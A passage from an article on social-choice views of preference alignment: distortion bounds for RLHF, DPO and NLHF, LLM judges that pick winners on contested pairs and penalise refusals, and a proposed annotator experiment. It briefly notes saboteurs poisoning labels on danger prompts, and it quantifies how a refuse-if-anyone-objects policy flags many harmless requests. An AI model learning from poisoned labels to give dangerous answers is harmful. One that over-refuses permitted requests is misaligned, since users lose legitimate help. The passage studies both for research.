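This limit is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches it. NLHF looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes, instead of giving each answer a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the same guarantee for versions of NLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

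RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Their distortion can be about twice as high when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to its starting version. The scores mainly fit the pairs that annotators compared most often. If the starting model hardly ever produces the most frequently compared answer, training must choose among other answers whose scores are less reliable. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related finding that the gap between pooling everyone's labels and averaging individual choice probabilities depends on how widely preferences vary.

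These are worst cases, and real populations may be easier to serve. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured value with ratings they had held back. Their method can give different answers to different groups of users, and the groups may overlap. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, so the group got roughly 93 percent of the value of its best fixed mixture of coffees, rather than 78 percent. But a developer must name the groups in advance, and four coffees are much simpler than open-ended answers.

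Distortion suits the view that labels reflect a range of opinions, because it measures what happens when people disagree rather than when somebody tampers with their labels.

### Judges that always pick a winner

Few experiments measure value to people directly. Most report a win rate from an LLM judge or a reward model, and the judge may treat one answer in every pair as better. The table gives the full results from Zhang and colleagues, who tested an LLM judge using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. Each figure is the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner.

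| Annotators' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences for opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could recognise many ties, but on MultiPref it named a winner as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often on contested pairs, except where people had strong opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. That is debatable, since the majority's favourite is a reasonable answer to which response is better. It becomes a problem when researchers treat that answer as everyone's preference.

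Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every prompt, and the judge always picks the majority's answer. If one model always gives the majority's answer and another always gives the minority's, the first model's win rate is 100 percent by the judge's verdicts but 60 percent by people's own choices. A training method that exaggerates majorities can therefore score higher with the judge than with users.

Judges also have preferences of their own. On contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues' judge usually preferred complying answers to refusals, and some kinds of refusal to others. Between two refusals, it favoured, by 77 percent to 12, the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help. A refusal that plainly said the model could not comply lost by 71 percent to 22.

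To see whether this affects real benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues audited WildBench, which uses an LLM judge on prompts from real users. They ran their rating classifier on answers from five leading models to predict which prompts would divide people, then read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement, about 5 percent of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of the six.

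The audit is small, and nobody collected new human labels to confirm that people would disagree about these answers. But it shows that a model can lose points for a consistent policy of refusing or asking. A robustness method that made a model more careful on such prompts could appear to have failed.

The size of an improvement can depend on the judge. Cho and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PLC-DPO beat the DPO version on 77 percent of the Vicuna benchmark's 80 prompts when a reward model judged, but on 61 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. On AlpacaEval 2, the same change of judge reduced PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO from 2.4 points to 0.25, although Claude judged only 200 of the prompts. Both judges ranked PLC-DPO first on both benchmarks, but their agreement doesn't show that either represents a divided public.

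### When people disagree about refusing

The choice of target matters more when an answer could hurt somebody. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that there are none, and the other is a list of some. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer the list and 20 percent prefer the other answer. As with the gift questions, R3M would flag all the minority's labels at λ = 0.75. Training should discount those labels if they are slips, but give them more weight if they come from people who know more about animals.

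Outlier methods are still important here because preserving disagreement isn't always safer. A saboteur who wants a model to give dangerous answers will target the prompts about danger, and a method that accepts every label as a sincere opinion will help them.

Developers can also reasonably argue that a vote should not decide these cases. The people at risk may not be users or annotators. A developer may know about laws or past misuse that annotators don't. And if a model complies with a fifth of dangerous requests because a fifth of people would allow it, attackers can get what they want by repeating the request. Zhang and colleagues accept that a developer may enforce one policy, such as refusing whenever anybody thinks the model should.

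That policy is very sensitive to mistakes. If four annotators each wrongly call 5 percent of harmless requests unsafe, 19 percent of harmless requests will be called unsafe by at least one of them. With 20 annotators, that rises to 64 percent. A developer who wants to protect minority concerns therefore has to find out which objections are mistakes, perhaps by asking the annotators to confirm their objections.

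Once a developer has chosen a policy, labels that contradict it are errors relative to that policy, and the methods of the outlier view make sense. The target is then the developer's policy rather than a preference shared by the public, so the developer can claim only that the model follows the policy despite faulty labels. Claiming that the model is robustly aligned with human preferences would require separate evidence that people support the policy.

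The choice of annotators can also influence the policy. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, removing the less consistent annotators changed some prompts' harm classifications. A developer who filters labels before measuring public support may get a different result.

### An experiment that could separate the views

The views predict different results when researchers go back to annotators, so an experiment could test them on the same data. It might use 1,000 pairs of answers in four equal groups: those where one answer contains a checkable error, those that differ mainly in style, those where one answer refuses, and those where "helpful" has two plausible meanings. The outlier view could be right about the errors and wrong about style, and an average over all pairs would hide that difference.

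Twenty people would label each pair. Ten would have to choose an answer, and the other ten could also say that both are good, both are bad, each is better in some way, or they have no opinion. That makes 20,000 labels, about half as many as MultiPref. Two weeks later, annotators would label some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. On the pairs with two meanings, they would also see a precise definition of "helpful" and separately say which answer they would rather receive.

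Researchers would then reverse 5 percent of the forced-choice labels and record which ones. Some reversals would be random and others would fall on close pairs, where filters are least reliable. The researchers would train DPO, rDPO, R3M, DPO-PRO, a mean-variance model and a version of DPO with ties on the same data.

If researchers record which labels they reverse, they can count both the errors a method finds and the honest labels it flags. Suppose people split 80 to 20 and researchers reverse 5 percent of the labels at random. Out of every 100 labels, the minority side now has 19 honest labels and 4 reversed ones. R3M with λ = 0.75 would flag all 23. It would catch 4 of the 5 reversed labels, a detection rate of 80 percent, but the detection rate alone would not show that 19 of the 23 flags were on honest labels.

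Researchers could then show the authors of the flagged but untouched labels what they had chosen, along with other people's reasons, and ask whether they still agreed. With 200 such labels, the share withdrawn would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points if the answers were independent. The views predict these results:

| View | Prediction for disputed labels |
|---|---|
| A few labels are wrong | Most authors withdraw the labels that outlier methods flag |
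| Labels are draws from a range of opinions | Authors stand by their labels and repeat them two weeks later |
| Indecision is an answer | People with the option often decline to choose on the same pairs, and say why |
| Some labels record no settled preference | Labels change about half the time, or follow the order of the answers |
| The standard is at fault | A precise definition removes most of the disagreement, but people still differ about which answer they would rather receive |

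The last step is to score the trained models with people who supplied no training labels. Zou and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested DARC, using one set of raters to choose answers and another to evaluate them. Against the answers with the highest average reward-model score, DARC's choices won 11 times, tied 80 and lost 9 on the least contested fifth of prompts, and won 51, tied 45 and lost 4 on the most contested fifth. An average over all the prompts would not have shown how much the benefit depended on disagreement.

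The held-out people should rate answers as well as compare them, because a head-to-head vote can tie a compromise that everybody likes with an answer that half of them love and half find worthless.
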